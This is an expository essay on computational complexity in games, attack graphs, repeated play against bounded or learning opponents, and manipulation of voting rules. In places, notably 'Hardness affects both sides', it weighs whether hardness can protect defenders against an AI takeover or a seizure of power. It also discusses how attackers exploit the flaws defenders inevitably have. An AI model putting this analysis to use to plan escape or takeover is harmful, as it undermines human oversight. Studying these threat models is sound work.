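With a payoff table, finding a flaw in a known strategy takes little more than arithmetic. For each of its own options, the attacker multiplies each payoff by the probability that the defender makes the matching choice, then adds up the results. The attacker's best option is the one with the highest total. If each side has 1,000 options, this takes about a million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If no total exceeds the value of the game, the same calculation proves that the strategy has no flaw. Checking a proposed solution is equally quick in a two-player game that is PPAD-complete to solve, and involves testing whether either player can gain by switching strategies.

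*Boolean games* are a simple model of the many games that have short rules but far too many options to list. Each player controls some variables, sets each one to true or false, and wins if a certain logical formula comes out true. A player with 40 variables has about a trillion options. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that, for any fixed number of players, deciding whether given strategies form an equilibrium is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in coNP.

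The proof is short. It starts from the question of whether a formula φ is a *tautology*, meaning that it is true for every assignment of its variables, which is a known coNP-complete problem. Ianovski gives one player control of all the variables in φ and of a new variable, *p*. This player wins if *p* and φ are both false:

$$\text{goal} = \neg p \land \neg \varphi$$

If the player currently sets *p* to true, it loses whatever the other variables are. It can gain by switching only if some assignment makes φ false, in which case it can choose that assignment and set *p* to false. The current strategy is therefore part of an equilibrium exactly when φ is a tautology.

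The construction can also model deterrence. Let *p* mean that a potential attacker does not attack, let the other variables describe the details of an attack, and let φ be the statement that the defence holds. If φ is "*a* or *b*", the attacker can break through by setting both *a* and *b* to false, and anyone can quickly check that this attack works. If φ is "*a* or not *a*", no attack works. For a complicated φ with 100 variables, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible attacks, and no known general method can confirm that all of them fail without an enormous amount of work in the worst case.

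Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, prove a similar result for two-player *circuit games*, in which a circuit computes the payoffs. They also start with a player who can accept a payoff of 0 or try to find an input that makes a circuit output 1. Because the gain is either 0 or 1, the problem stays hard for any permitted error below 1. Even checking that no attack gains more than 0.99 is therefore hard for a defender.

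Finding flaws is not always easier than ruling them out. A method that finds a flaw whenever there is one can also prove safety, because if it finds nothing, there is no flaw. The attacker's advantage comes from methods that miss some flaws. A search that finds 60% of the existing flaws is very useful to an attacker, but when it finds nothing, the defender has only weak evidence of safety.

How much harder it is to solve a Boolean game depends on what counts as a solution. When the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, deciding whether some option beats it is in NP. Deciding whether a player has one option that wins against every reply is complete for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Ianovski credits this result to Paul Dunne and Wiebe van der Hoek. Ianovski also proves that when two players with opposed interests can randomize, deciding whether one of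 them can guarantee more than a certain average payoff is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. As with NEXP, mathematicians have proved that no efficient method solves every problem in EXP.

Beating a known strategy can be far easier than winning in general, as one of Ianovski's examples shows. Each player sets 20 variables, and the attacker wins if all of its settings match the defender's. An attacker who knows the defender's settings can copy them and win. But no choice of settings wins against every defender, and against a defender who chooses at random, the attacker wins one time in 1,048,576. The example also shows that a game with short rules and many options can still be easy to solve. Its payoff table would have about a trillion entries, but perfect play for both sides is to set every variable at random.

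When many players randomize, even checking a proposed flaw can be hard. If 50 other players each choose between two options, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and a deviation may help in some and not in others. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that an exact check is then a difficult counting problem. But if each player has only two options and a small error is acceptable, random sampling makes the check easy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 26,500 simulated rounds are enough to estimate an average payoff to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many players there are. An attacker who will settle for a substantial gain rarely needs the exact figure.

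| Game | Solving it | Checking whether known strategies are free of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, payoff table | Easy | Easy |
| Two players, not zero-sum, payoff table | PPAD-complete | Easy |
| Two players, zero-sum, short rules with many options | EXP-complete to find the exact value | coNP-complete |
| Many players with two options each, payoffs from a circuit | At least as hard as two-player games with a payoff table | Hard exactly, easy with a small permitted error |

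The contrast between tables and short rules also holds for equilibria in which nobody randomizes. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes that when a game is written as a table, a computer can find such an equilibrium by going through the entries. When the game is given by short rules instead, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

A strategy can pass an equilibrium check and still respond poorly to moves that the opponent would make only by mistake. In 1978, the economist Roger Myerson proposed a stricter standard called *proper equilibrium*, under which players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, note that even verifying a proper equilibrium in a two-player game is NP-hard. Defenders who want to prepare for an attacker's mistakes therefore lack the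 quick check that a payoff table normally allows.

### Attack paths and ways to block them

Computer security offers a more concrete comparison between attacking and defending. An *attack graph* shows every sequence of steps by which an intruder could reach a goal, such as control of a database. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) reports that security testers drew these graphs by hand, which was slow and error-prone for large systems. The paper generates them automatically with *model checking*, in which a program explores a system's possible states and looks for violations of a rule. If the rule is "no intruder controls the database", each violation is an attack.

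Once the graph exists, finding one attack path is easy. An ordinary search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and finding the shortest path is not much harder. The defender's task is to find the smallest set of security measures that blocks every path. Jha and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard. That problem is to find the fewest items that include at least one from each set in a collection. Here, each set contains the measures that would block one of the attacks.

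Jha and colleagues propose a greedy method that repeatedly picks the most useful remaining measure, and they prove a bound on how far its result can be from the best one. Suppose there are six attack paths, and updating the web server blocks paths 1, 2 and 3, updating the mail server blocks paths 4, 5 and 6, and adding a second login step blocks paths 2, 3, 4 and 5. A greedy defender starts with the login step because it blocks the most paths, and then still needs both updates to block paths 1 and 6, even though the two updates alone would have blocked all six.

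This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage. A defender who can use every available measure doesn't need to find the smallest set, and one who uses three measures where two would do is just as safe. Finding the smallest set is also hard only when some measures block several steps each. If every measure cut a single link in the graph, a standard method would efficiently find the smallest set that separates the intruder from the goal. The difficulty therefore increases the resources that defence requires, but doesn't make defence impossible.

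An attack graph contains only the attacks its builders thought to model, which is a bigger problem for the defender. Finding an attack in the graph is quick only once someone has built it, and the graph can be too large to build. A network of 30 computers, each either secure or compromised, has about a billion possible states.

### Hardness affects both sides

Complexity limits the defender as well as the attacker, though people who cite it as protection against an AI takeover usually apply it only to the attacker. A defender who can't solve the game can't reliably play it perfectly. A government still has to post guards, promote officers and secure its networks, and it does so by habit, law, budget and guesswork. If those methods always produced perfect play, they would be a practical way to solve the game, so if no practical way exists, they must produce flawed strategies in at least some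 cases. Even Go programs that beat the best human players have exploitable flaws.

This weakens the argument that an attacker would need to solve an intractable problem. The attacker faces people and institutions with the same computational limits, not the perfect opponent that the problem assumes, and it needs only to do well against what they actually do. But these limits show only that we should expect flaws, not how large the flaws are or whether anyone can find them.

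A flaw may be easy to verify and still very hard to find. In the deterrence example with 100 variables, only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible attacks may succeed. An attacker who is told which one can confirm it immediately, but would almost certainly never find it by searching blindly. Real defences are this hard to search only if they give an attacker no clues, such as a partial success that shows it is getting closer.

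Some flaws are also too small to matter. Suppose the defender in the 20-variable matching game always sets its first variable to false and chooses the rest at random. An attacker who knows this doubles its chance of winning, but only to one in 524,288. To show that a flaw could lead to a seizure of power, someone has to show that exploiting it brings a large enough gain.

A defender whose strategy has no flaw can still lose. Suppose an attacker picks one of three gates and the defender can guard only one. Perfect play for the defender is to guard each gate a third of the time. This strategy has an exploitability of zero, but the attacker still gets in two thirds of the time. The defender has too few guards, and better computation won't fix that. The same applies to a government with too few loyal troops, or to an AI developer that has to defend more computers than it can watch.

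With many players, even a perfect equilibrium may offer little safety. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by switching strategies alone, but people who want to seize power usually act together. Suppose three generals each decide whether to stay loyal or mutiny. If fewer than two mutiny, each loyal general gets 1 and a lone mutineer gets 0. If two or more mutiny, each mutineer gets 2 and a general who stayed loyal gets 0. It is an equilibrium for all three to stay loyal, because a general who mutinies alone drops from 1 to 0. But any two generals who trust each other can raise their payoffs from 1 to 2 by mutinying together.

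In game theory, the *core* is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members by changing only their own strategies. Universal loyalty isn't in the core of this game. This is easy to see with three generals, but 30 officers can form more than a billion groups. Ianovski reports that checking whether a given outcome is in the core is coNP-complete in a version of Boolean games where actions have costs.

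All three generals mutinying is also an equilibrium in this example, since a general who stays loyal while the other two mutiny gets nothing. So a general who plays the loyal equilibrium perfectly is safe only if at least one of the others plays it too. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium.

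## When exploiting an imperfect opponent is itself hard

An attacker who knows the defender's strategy and has a table of the payoffs can calculate the best response with simple arithmetic. Repeated contests are harder because the defender may react to the attacker's earlier moves, so the attacker has to plan ahead. The attacker may also have to learn the defender's strategy by playing. A defender can therefore have large flaws and still be very hard to exploit.

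### Opponents with limited memory

Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a *finite automaton*, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other players' moves determine the next state. The strategy tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An automaton with more states can distinguish more histories of play.

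A single known automaton is easy to exploit. Draw each of its states as a point, and each move available to the attacker there as an arrow to the next state, labeled with the payoff. The attacker's best plan is to reach the loop of arrows with the highest average payoff and stay on it. A standard method finds this loop efficiently, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) notes. For an automaton with 100 states and an attacker with two moves, there are only 200 arrows to consider.

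The number of opponents matters more than how many states each one has. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that finding a best response to several known automata is easy for any fixed number of players, but hard when the number isn't fixed. Together, the opponents behave like one large automaton with a state for every combination of their individual states. Two opponents with 10 states each have 100 combinations, while 20 such opponents have 10<sup>20</sup>. Plotters who have to manage 20 officials, all reacting to one another, may face a similar problem even if each official is predictable. The problem gets much easier if the plotters need only two or three of the officials, or can deal with each one separately.

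A similar difficulty arises with a single opponent if the attacker doesn't know which automaton it faces. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that it is then hard to find a best response, or even to check whether a proposed automaton is one. Each move helps the attacker tell the candidates apart but also changes each candidate's state, so the attacker has to track them all. Both tasks can be done efficiently if the attacker knows a limit on the number of candidates. Intelligence that narrows a defender down to three or four types is therefore very valuable, even if it doesn't identify the right one.

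### Randomness as protection

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. The value of the game is zero. An automaton that doesn't randomize has the worst possible flaw in this game. Its state determines its next move, so anyone who works out the state can win every round.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger an attacker's automaton must be to exploit a defender's limited memory in a zero-sum game. If the defender has *n* states and the attacker has *n*², *n*<sup>10</sup> or any other fixed power of *n*, the attacker's average payoff approaches the value of the game as *n* grows, so the extra memory gives it no advantage in the limit.

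The defender gets this protection by choosing its automaton at random. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Before the game starts, the defender flips a coin *n* times and lists the results, then plays through the list over and over. The automaton needs *n* states, one for each place in the list.

During the first *n* rounds, no attacker can do better than guess. After that the list repeats, and an attacker who remembered it could win every round. But an automaton with *m* states can begin the next pass through the list in only *m* different ways, so it has only *m* plans to choose from. Any one plan is very unlikely to do well against a random list. The chance that at least one of them wins more than ε points per round on average is at most

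$$m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$$

With a list of 10,000 moves, an attacker with a trillion states has less than one chance in a billion of averaging more than 0.1 points per round.

The defender needs the coin flips because any particular list of moves loses every round to some automaton of the same size that plays the winning reply to each move. Neyman shows that a defender can do without chance if its number of memory states *n* grows faster than *m* log *m*, where *m* is the attacker's number.

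The theorem gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker regains its advantage once its automaton is exponentially larger than the defender's. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, put the threshold for predicting a defender with *n* states near 2<sup>n</sup> states when each side has two moves. Each bit of computer memory doubles the number of states a machine can be in, so an attacker needs only 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes, to reach the threshold against a defender with 10,000 states. An attacker who keeps a written record of the defender's moves has already crossed it, so the defender has to keep generating new randomness during play to stay unpredictable.

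### Combination locks

An attacker may also have to discover a weakness by trial and error. The standard hard case is the *combination lock*, an opponent with one state in which the attacker can collect a high payoff for as long as it likes. Only one particular sequence of moves leads to that state, and the payoff is low everywhere else. Fortnow and Whang used this example in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* to show that learning to exploit an automaton can take exponentially many rounds.

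Suppose the attacker must find a sequence of 20 moves with two options each, and a wrong move sends them back to the start without revealing where the mistake was. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so trying them one by one takes up to that many attempts, and about half as many on average. Whether this is a good defence depends on how quickly the attacker can make attempts. A program that can try 1,000 sequences a second will find the right one within 18 minutes, but someone who can try only one a day may need almost 2,900 years. If the attacker instead learned after each correct move that it was correct, they would make at most 20 mistakes.

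A lock can also punish exploration. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes an automaton for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of the automaton's states form a cycle of moves that gives each side an agreed average payoff. Any departure from the cycle leads into a chain of punishing states, and the only way out is to play a secret random string of moves. If the automaton has 40 states, a newcomer who guesses has about one chance in a million of completing the first cycle without a mistake. After a mistake, the newcomer must find the right string among about a million possibilities.

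The punishment can also be permanent. An automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the opponent's first defection and then defect forever. An attacker who tests such a defender by defecting loses any chance to use what it learns. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies vengeful, and had to allow for a "grace period" in their analysis to account for them.

Most of the difficulty comes from arbitrary detail. Mor and colleagues also consider the simplest automata that can support each pair of average payoffs. Fewer than 24*Q*³ of these have *Q* states, and an opponent can learn which one it faces in a reasonable time. For 100 states, there are at most 24 million candidates, while a lock of the same size has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible secret strings. Real officials and organizations mostly follow habits and written rules, which are usually much more regular than a random string.

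Freund and colleagues give a more general condition for quick learning. They define an automaton's *cover time* as the number of random moves needed for a better than even chance of visiting every state, from any starting state. A combination lock has a very large cover time. If the cover time is moderate, their algorithm efficiently builds an approximate model of the opponent, then plays the best loop in the model. This works even if the opponent flips a biased coin in each state to choose its move.

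It also matters whether the attacker has to influence the opponent or only predict it. In matching pennies there is always a winning move, so prediction is enough, and Fortnow and Whang found an efficient way to learn to beat any automaton that doesn't randomize. Freund and colleagues contrast this with a game they call *contract*, where the attacker gets a payoff only if both sides sign. Predicting that the opponent won't sign doesn't help, so the attacker has to find moves that make it willing. Guessing which gate a guard will watch is like matching pennies, while winning over a general is more like contract. Locks are therefore a better defence against the second kind of attack.

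Some biased opponents are far easier to exploit. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* includes one who always plays the move that beats the attacker's previous move. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who knows this habit can try each move once, note the replies, and win every round after the fourth, even without being told the rules.

### Opponents who learn

An adaptive defender who follows a known learning rule is predictable in principle, but the attacker's own moves shape what the defender learns. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting attacks to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. The paper mainly studies opponents who *follow the leader*, meaning they always play whatever would have done best against all of the attacker's past moves.

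Luring such an opponent into a mistake can take a long time. In one game, the attacker has only five moves, and the opponent makes its single costly mistake only after the attacker has exactly balanced the number of times it has played four of them. With the game's payoffs, this takes at least 12,900 rounds, and the attacker collects its reward in the next round.

Ahmadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff against this kind of opponent, even in zero-sum games. This is a strong result for defenders because it covers even an attacker who would accept 1% of the optimum. But it does not settle whether the problem stays hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that remain small compared with the number of rounds. It is also a worst-case result about games with many moves. With three moves on each side and 1,000 rounds,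 an exact method needs roughly 27 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

If the opponent remembers only recent rounds, an attacker with few moves and no negative payoffs can efficiently get at least half of the best possible total payoff. The method divides the game into blocks as long as the opponent's memory. In the best possible plan, either the odd or the even blocks account for at least half of the total payoff, so the attacker uses every other block to shape what the opponent remembers and the blocks in between to profit from it.

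More careful learners change their behavior gradually. One standard rule, *multiplicative weights*, steadily raises the probability of moves that have done well. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners (2025)* shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come close to the best total payoff against this rule in every game. The problem becomes easy if the learning rate is zero, because the opponent then doesn't adapt.

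*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this hardness to many other learning rules and to attackers who can randomize. The proof reverses the search for 300 mutual friends, so the task is to find a large group in which no two people are friends. The attacker earns money by first preparing a member of the network and then collecting from that member. If it has prepared two people who are friends, the learner switches to an "alarm" move that earns the attacker nothing. Planning a profitable campaign therefore requires finding such a group. The attacker knows the learning rule and all the payoffs, so the difficulty is entirely in the planning.

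These hard games are not zero-sum. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, an attacker who best-responds in each round does almost as well as possible against any *no-regret* learner, one whose average payoff approaches what its best single move would have earned in hindsight. But even the best attack on such a learner earns almost nothing beyond the value of the game in the long run. A defender in a zero-sum contest can thus get good protection from a sound learning rule, without relying on any computationally hard problem.

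### Opponents who make random mistakes

People often choose better moves more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. The *quantal response* model describes this behavior. In its most common form, a player whose move *a* has an expected payoff of *u(a)* chooses it with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

where λ measures how rational the player is. If λ is 1 and three moves have expected payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the player chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and for very large λ it is almost always the best one.

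The attacker wants the strategy that does best after the opponent has responded in this way. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding it can be NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even if they are zero-sum. The proof makes a game out of the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two piles with equal totals. The attacker divides the numbers, the opponent chooses a pile, and the attacker scores the total of that pile. An extra part of the game stops the attacker from splitting individual numbers. The opponent usually chooses the smaller pile, so the attacker does best when the piles are equal.

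The hardness in this construction may matter little in practice. The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 divide into two piles of 15, which guarantees the attacker 15. If the attacker uses piles of 14 and 16 instead and λ is 1, it still gets about 14.2 on average. For long lists of large numbers, an exactly equal division can be very hard to find, but a nearly equal one is usually easy.

Milec and colleagues also tested methods that don't compute the exact optimum. One of them trains against an opponent who sometimes makes quantal mistakes and sometimes best-responds. In a version of the card game Goofspiel with almost 100 million possible histories, this method gained 2.412 points above the value of the game against a quantal opponent, while a strategy close to equilibrium gained 1.191. But its strategy had an exploitability of 3.849, compared with 0.115 for the near-equilibrium strategy. An attacker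 with the wrong model of its opponent could therefore lose about three times as much as it had hoped to gain by deviating from equilibrium.

The equilibrium strategy contains no model of the opponent's mistakes, yet it earned about half as much as the strategy designed to exploit them. A stronger player can profit from a weaker one's mistakes without identifying any particular flaw. But doing so requires a strategy close to equilibrium, which may be too hard to compute in large games that aren't zero-sum.

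### Inside knowledge and single attempts

Much of this protection depends on the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who can read the rules of the 20-move lock can trace the sequence back from its last state in 20 steps. An attacker with a working copy of the defence can run a million trials without alerting anyone or triggering a punishment. Attackers can realistically copy a defender that is software, but they can only study the past behaviour of a general or a ministry. Ahmadi and colleagues show that partial knowledge also helps. If the opponent uses one of a few known rules with short memories, an attacker can learn by playing and still get about half of the optimum in the long run, provided it has a neutral move that clears the opponent's memory.

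An attacker who has a complete copy of the defender's strategy may still struggle to exploit it. The copy doesn't reveal the results of coins the defender hasn't flipped yet. Chen and Tang, who model players as programs with limited running time, found that computing a best response to a strategy can be much harder than carrying the strategy out. Freund and colleagues proved that if an automaton's next state is partly random, even approximating the best payoff against it is PSPACE-complete, although the attacker has its complete description. Their result covers only fairly precise approximations, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of states *n* grows. An efficient method that falls a tenth of a point per round short of the best payoff could still exist.

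Learning by playing works much less well for an attacker with only one try, because the methods that beat automata and biased opponents lose some rounds at first and make up for them later. A single blind attempt at the 20-move lock has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. The attacker therefore has to learn what it needs beforehand, by spying, practicing on something similar or recruiting an insider.

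A single decisive round can also hurt the defender. A player who plays matching pennies perfectly still loses half of the rounds. Over thousands of rounds the wins and losses cancel out, but if control of a country depends on one round, the attacker has an even chance of taking it.

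## Hard problems used as a defence in voting and encryption

Researchers have tried to use hard computational problems to protect elections, by choosing voting rules that are hard to cheat, and engineers use such problems to protect most digital communication. The approach has worked far better for communication, even though the election problems are harder in theory. They are among the hardest in NP, and factoring large numbers, which protects many encrypted messages, probably isn't.

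### Every reasonable voting rule has a flaw

In a ranked election, each voter lists the candidates in order of preference, and a voting rule picks the winner from the lists. A voter *manipulates* the election by submitting a false ranking that leads to a result they prefer. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that voters can sometimes manipulate any rule under which at least three candidates can win, unless the rule is a dictatorship, where one voter's preferences alone decide the result (as stated in Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*).

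*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), a survey of the field, gives an example with 209 voters and the *Borda count*. With three candidates, this rule awards two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. The real preferences are L, B, U for 104 voters, B, L, U for 98, and U, B, L for seven. If everyone votes honestly, B beats L by one point. But L's supporters can take points from B by moving U, who seems to have no chance, into second place.

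| Who moves U into second place | L | B | U | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 306 | 307 | 14 | B |
| Two supporters of L | 306 | 305 | 16 | L |
| All 104 supporters of L | 306 | 203 | 118 | L |
| All supporters of L and all supporters of B | 208 | 203 | 216 | U |

Two voters can change the winner. If both camps use the exploit, they elect the candidate whom 202 of the 209 voters like least. The exploit is very easy to find, but it works only if the other side doesn't copy it.

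### Choosing a rule that is hard to manipulate

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem proves that a flaw exists but doesn't establish how hard it is to find. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) therefore looked for voting rules under which officials can count the votes efficiently but a manipulator can't efficiently work out how to cheat. To be cautious, they assumed that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot.

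They found that many common rules fail this test, including the Borda count and plurality voting. A simple greedy method can manipulate them. The manipulator puts their favorite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can be placed there without beating the favorite. In the example above, one supporter of L who knows the other 208 ballots puts L first, which gives L 306 points. Putting B second would bring B to 307, so the manipulator puts U second and B last, and L ties with B.

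Bartholdi and colleagues then found a rule that defeats the greedy method. Under *Copeland's rule*, every pair of candidates meets in a one-on-one majority contest, and the candidate with the best record wins. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten. Chess federations have used similar tie-breaks. Moving one candidate up the ballot may also help everyone who has beaten that candidate, so a manipulator can't easily judge one place on the ballot without considering the rest.

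To prove that manipulating this rule is NP-complete, they turned a logical formula into an election:

1. Each variable becomes two candidates, one for the variable and one for its negation. The two are tied in their one-on-one contest, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of them wins it.
2. Each clause, which joins three of these variables or negations with "or", becomes a rival of the manipulator's favorite. The rival is level with the favorite on the main score but three points behind on the tie-break.
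3. Each rival has beaten the three candidates that stand for the parts of its clause. If all three win their undecided contests, the rival catches up with the favorite.
4. The favorite therefore wins outright only if at least one of the three loses in every clause. If losing counts as "true", this is the same as making the whole formula true.

Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved that the *single transferable vote* (STV), which Irish voters use to elect their president, is also NP-hard to manipulate. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice.

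### Elections with few candidates

These proofs require many candidates. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, and a single manipulator who knows the other ballots can try them all. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm found that manipulation can still be hard with few candidates when several manipulators work together and their votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do.

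A small case shows how their proof for the Borda count works. Shareholders are choosing among a, b and p. Eleven votes rank them a, b, p and another eleven rank them b, a, p, so a and b have 33 points each and p has none. Three allies who hold 6, 6 and 12 votes want p to win. Ranking p first gives it 48 points, but they must also give 24 points to their second choices. If they split these evenly, a and b finish with 45 each and p wins. Any other split gives one of them at least 51, and p loses.

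An even split of the votes is obvious with three allies, but many allies who hold large and irregular numbers of votes face the NP-hard problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Conitzer and Sandholm proved similar results for STV with three candidates and for Copeland's rule with four.

Preventing a win tends to be much easier than securing one. Under the Borda count and Copeland's rule, allies who want to stop a candidate h can take each rival in turn, rank that rival first and h last, and check the result. If none of these ballots stops h, no other ballots the allies could cast will. With four candidates, this takes three checks. Under STV, however, stopping a candidate is NP-complete even with four candidates.

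In a struggle over who governs, this difference may help the defenders. Plotters who want to install a particular ruler need that person to win, while their opponents may only need to keep that person out. But the same difference helps attackers who would be satisfied with deadlock.

### Typical elections

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein questioned whether the hard cases matter. They studied rules that give points for each place on the ballot, such as the Borda count, in work that Faliszewski and Procaccia summarize. A group of manipulators much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result. A group much larger than the square root almost always can, by ranking its candidate first and spreading the last places evenly among the others. With 10,000 voters, only groups of around 100 might therefore face a hard problem.

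Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein later proved a result that is more useful to an attacker. Under the Borda count, a greedy method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. If at least 50 people are needed to elect their candidate with perfect planning, 51 can do it with a quick calculation, so the difficulty of planning perfectly protects the election only from a group of exactly 50.

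Friedgut and colleagues looked for a result that would cover every reasonable rule. They imagined voters whose preferences are completely random, and let *M<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that voter *i* gains by replacing their true ranking with a random one. For three alternatives and *n* voters, they proved that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \ge C\varepsilon^6$$

Here *C* is a fixed positive number, and ε measures how far the rule is from being a dictatorship or from allowing only two possible winners. A randomly chosen voter who submits a random ballot therefore succeeds with a probability of at least *C*ε<sup>6</sup>/*n*. This lower bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of voters, *n*.

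With three alternatives there are only six rankings to try, so this theorem has no direct bearing on computational hardness, as Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to four or more alternatives for rules that treat all alternatives alike. They concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then removed the condition of equal treatment. With *k* alternatives, they proved that the chance that some voter can manipulate is at least

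$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}$$

For ten voters, four alternatives and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about 10<sup>−221</sup>, far less than the chance of guessing a modern encryption key on the first try. Mossel and Rácz say they didn't try to find the best bound, and the true chance is surely much higher for familiar rules. The theorem shows that no reasonable rule makes opportunities for manipulation exponentially rare as elections grow, at least when votes are random, but it doesn't guarantee a manipulator in a real committee any such opportunity.

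Experiments give more information about elections of realistic size. For *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) wrote a program that either finds a ballot that lets one manipulator succeed or proves that none exists. The table compares the program's average running times with those of an earlier method, for random votes on a desktop computer of the time.

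| Number of voters and of candidates | Earlier method | Walsh's method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 1.8 hours | 3 minutes |

The worst-case estimate for 128 candidates is more than 10<sup>26</sup> steps, but Walsh's program needed about 159,000 on average. Between the last two rows, its work grew by about 8% for each added voter and candidate, compared with 62% per candidate in the worst case. The growth is still exponential, so the program would take too long on large enough elections. But Walsh found that when there are many voters, a single manipulator can rarely change the result.

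Real votes gave similar results. Walsh sampled votes from a university hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that the problem is easy for one manipulator in any STV election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, did find some hard cases. Under the *veto rule*, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose there are three candidates and everyone outside a group of manipulators vetoes the group's favorite. If the group has exactly twice the others' total weight, it must split its vetoes exactly equally between the two rivals for its favorite to win. For 20 manipulators, finding such a split became hard when their weights ranged up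 to about a million. But adding one voter of similar weight who vetoed at random made the problem easy again. Voters would have to coordinate very carefully to create such a case, and they have no reason to.

### Objections to the easy results

Some complexity theorists thought their colleagues had dismissed the defence too quickly. Procaccia and Rosenschein had defined a type of test distribution that was supposed to concentrate on hard cases, so that a method that did well on it would also do well on other plausible distributions. In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) showed that the definition's three basic conditions are too weak. They constructed a distribution that meets all three and makes even the satisfiability of logical formulas look easy. The construction works because each length has one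 formula that is obviously satisfiable and another that obviously isn't. Procaccia and Rosenschein had two further conditions specific to voting, so this doesn't refute their result about elections.

Erdélyi and colleagues also noted that the result concerns how often a method is correct, not how long a correct method takes on average. Even if a method is right 99% of the time, there may be no efficient way to handle the other 1%. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, made the same complaint about several such results, and added that many hold only for particular distributions. These objections matter for classifying the problem but are less reassuring to a defender, because an attacker may be satisfied with a method that works 99% of the time.

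Friedgut and colleagues cautioned that even if random manipulation succeeds reasonably often on average, a small share of voters may account for all the successes, while most voters have no efficient way to manipulate or no way at all. Real votes are also far from random. Faliszewski and Procaccia concluded that all the work up to 2010 suggested that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that the question was still open.

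The strongest argument for this defence is that manipulators rarely know how others will vote. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that if manipulation is hard for a group of weighted voters who know all the other votes, it is also hard for a single voter who knows only their probabilities. Dey (2016) likewise found in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* that incomplete information makes manipulation intractable under many common voting rules. Dey also found that detecting a possible manipulation can be easy even when carrying one out is hard, which gives election officials another way to respond.

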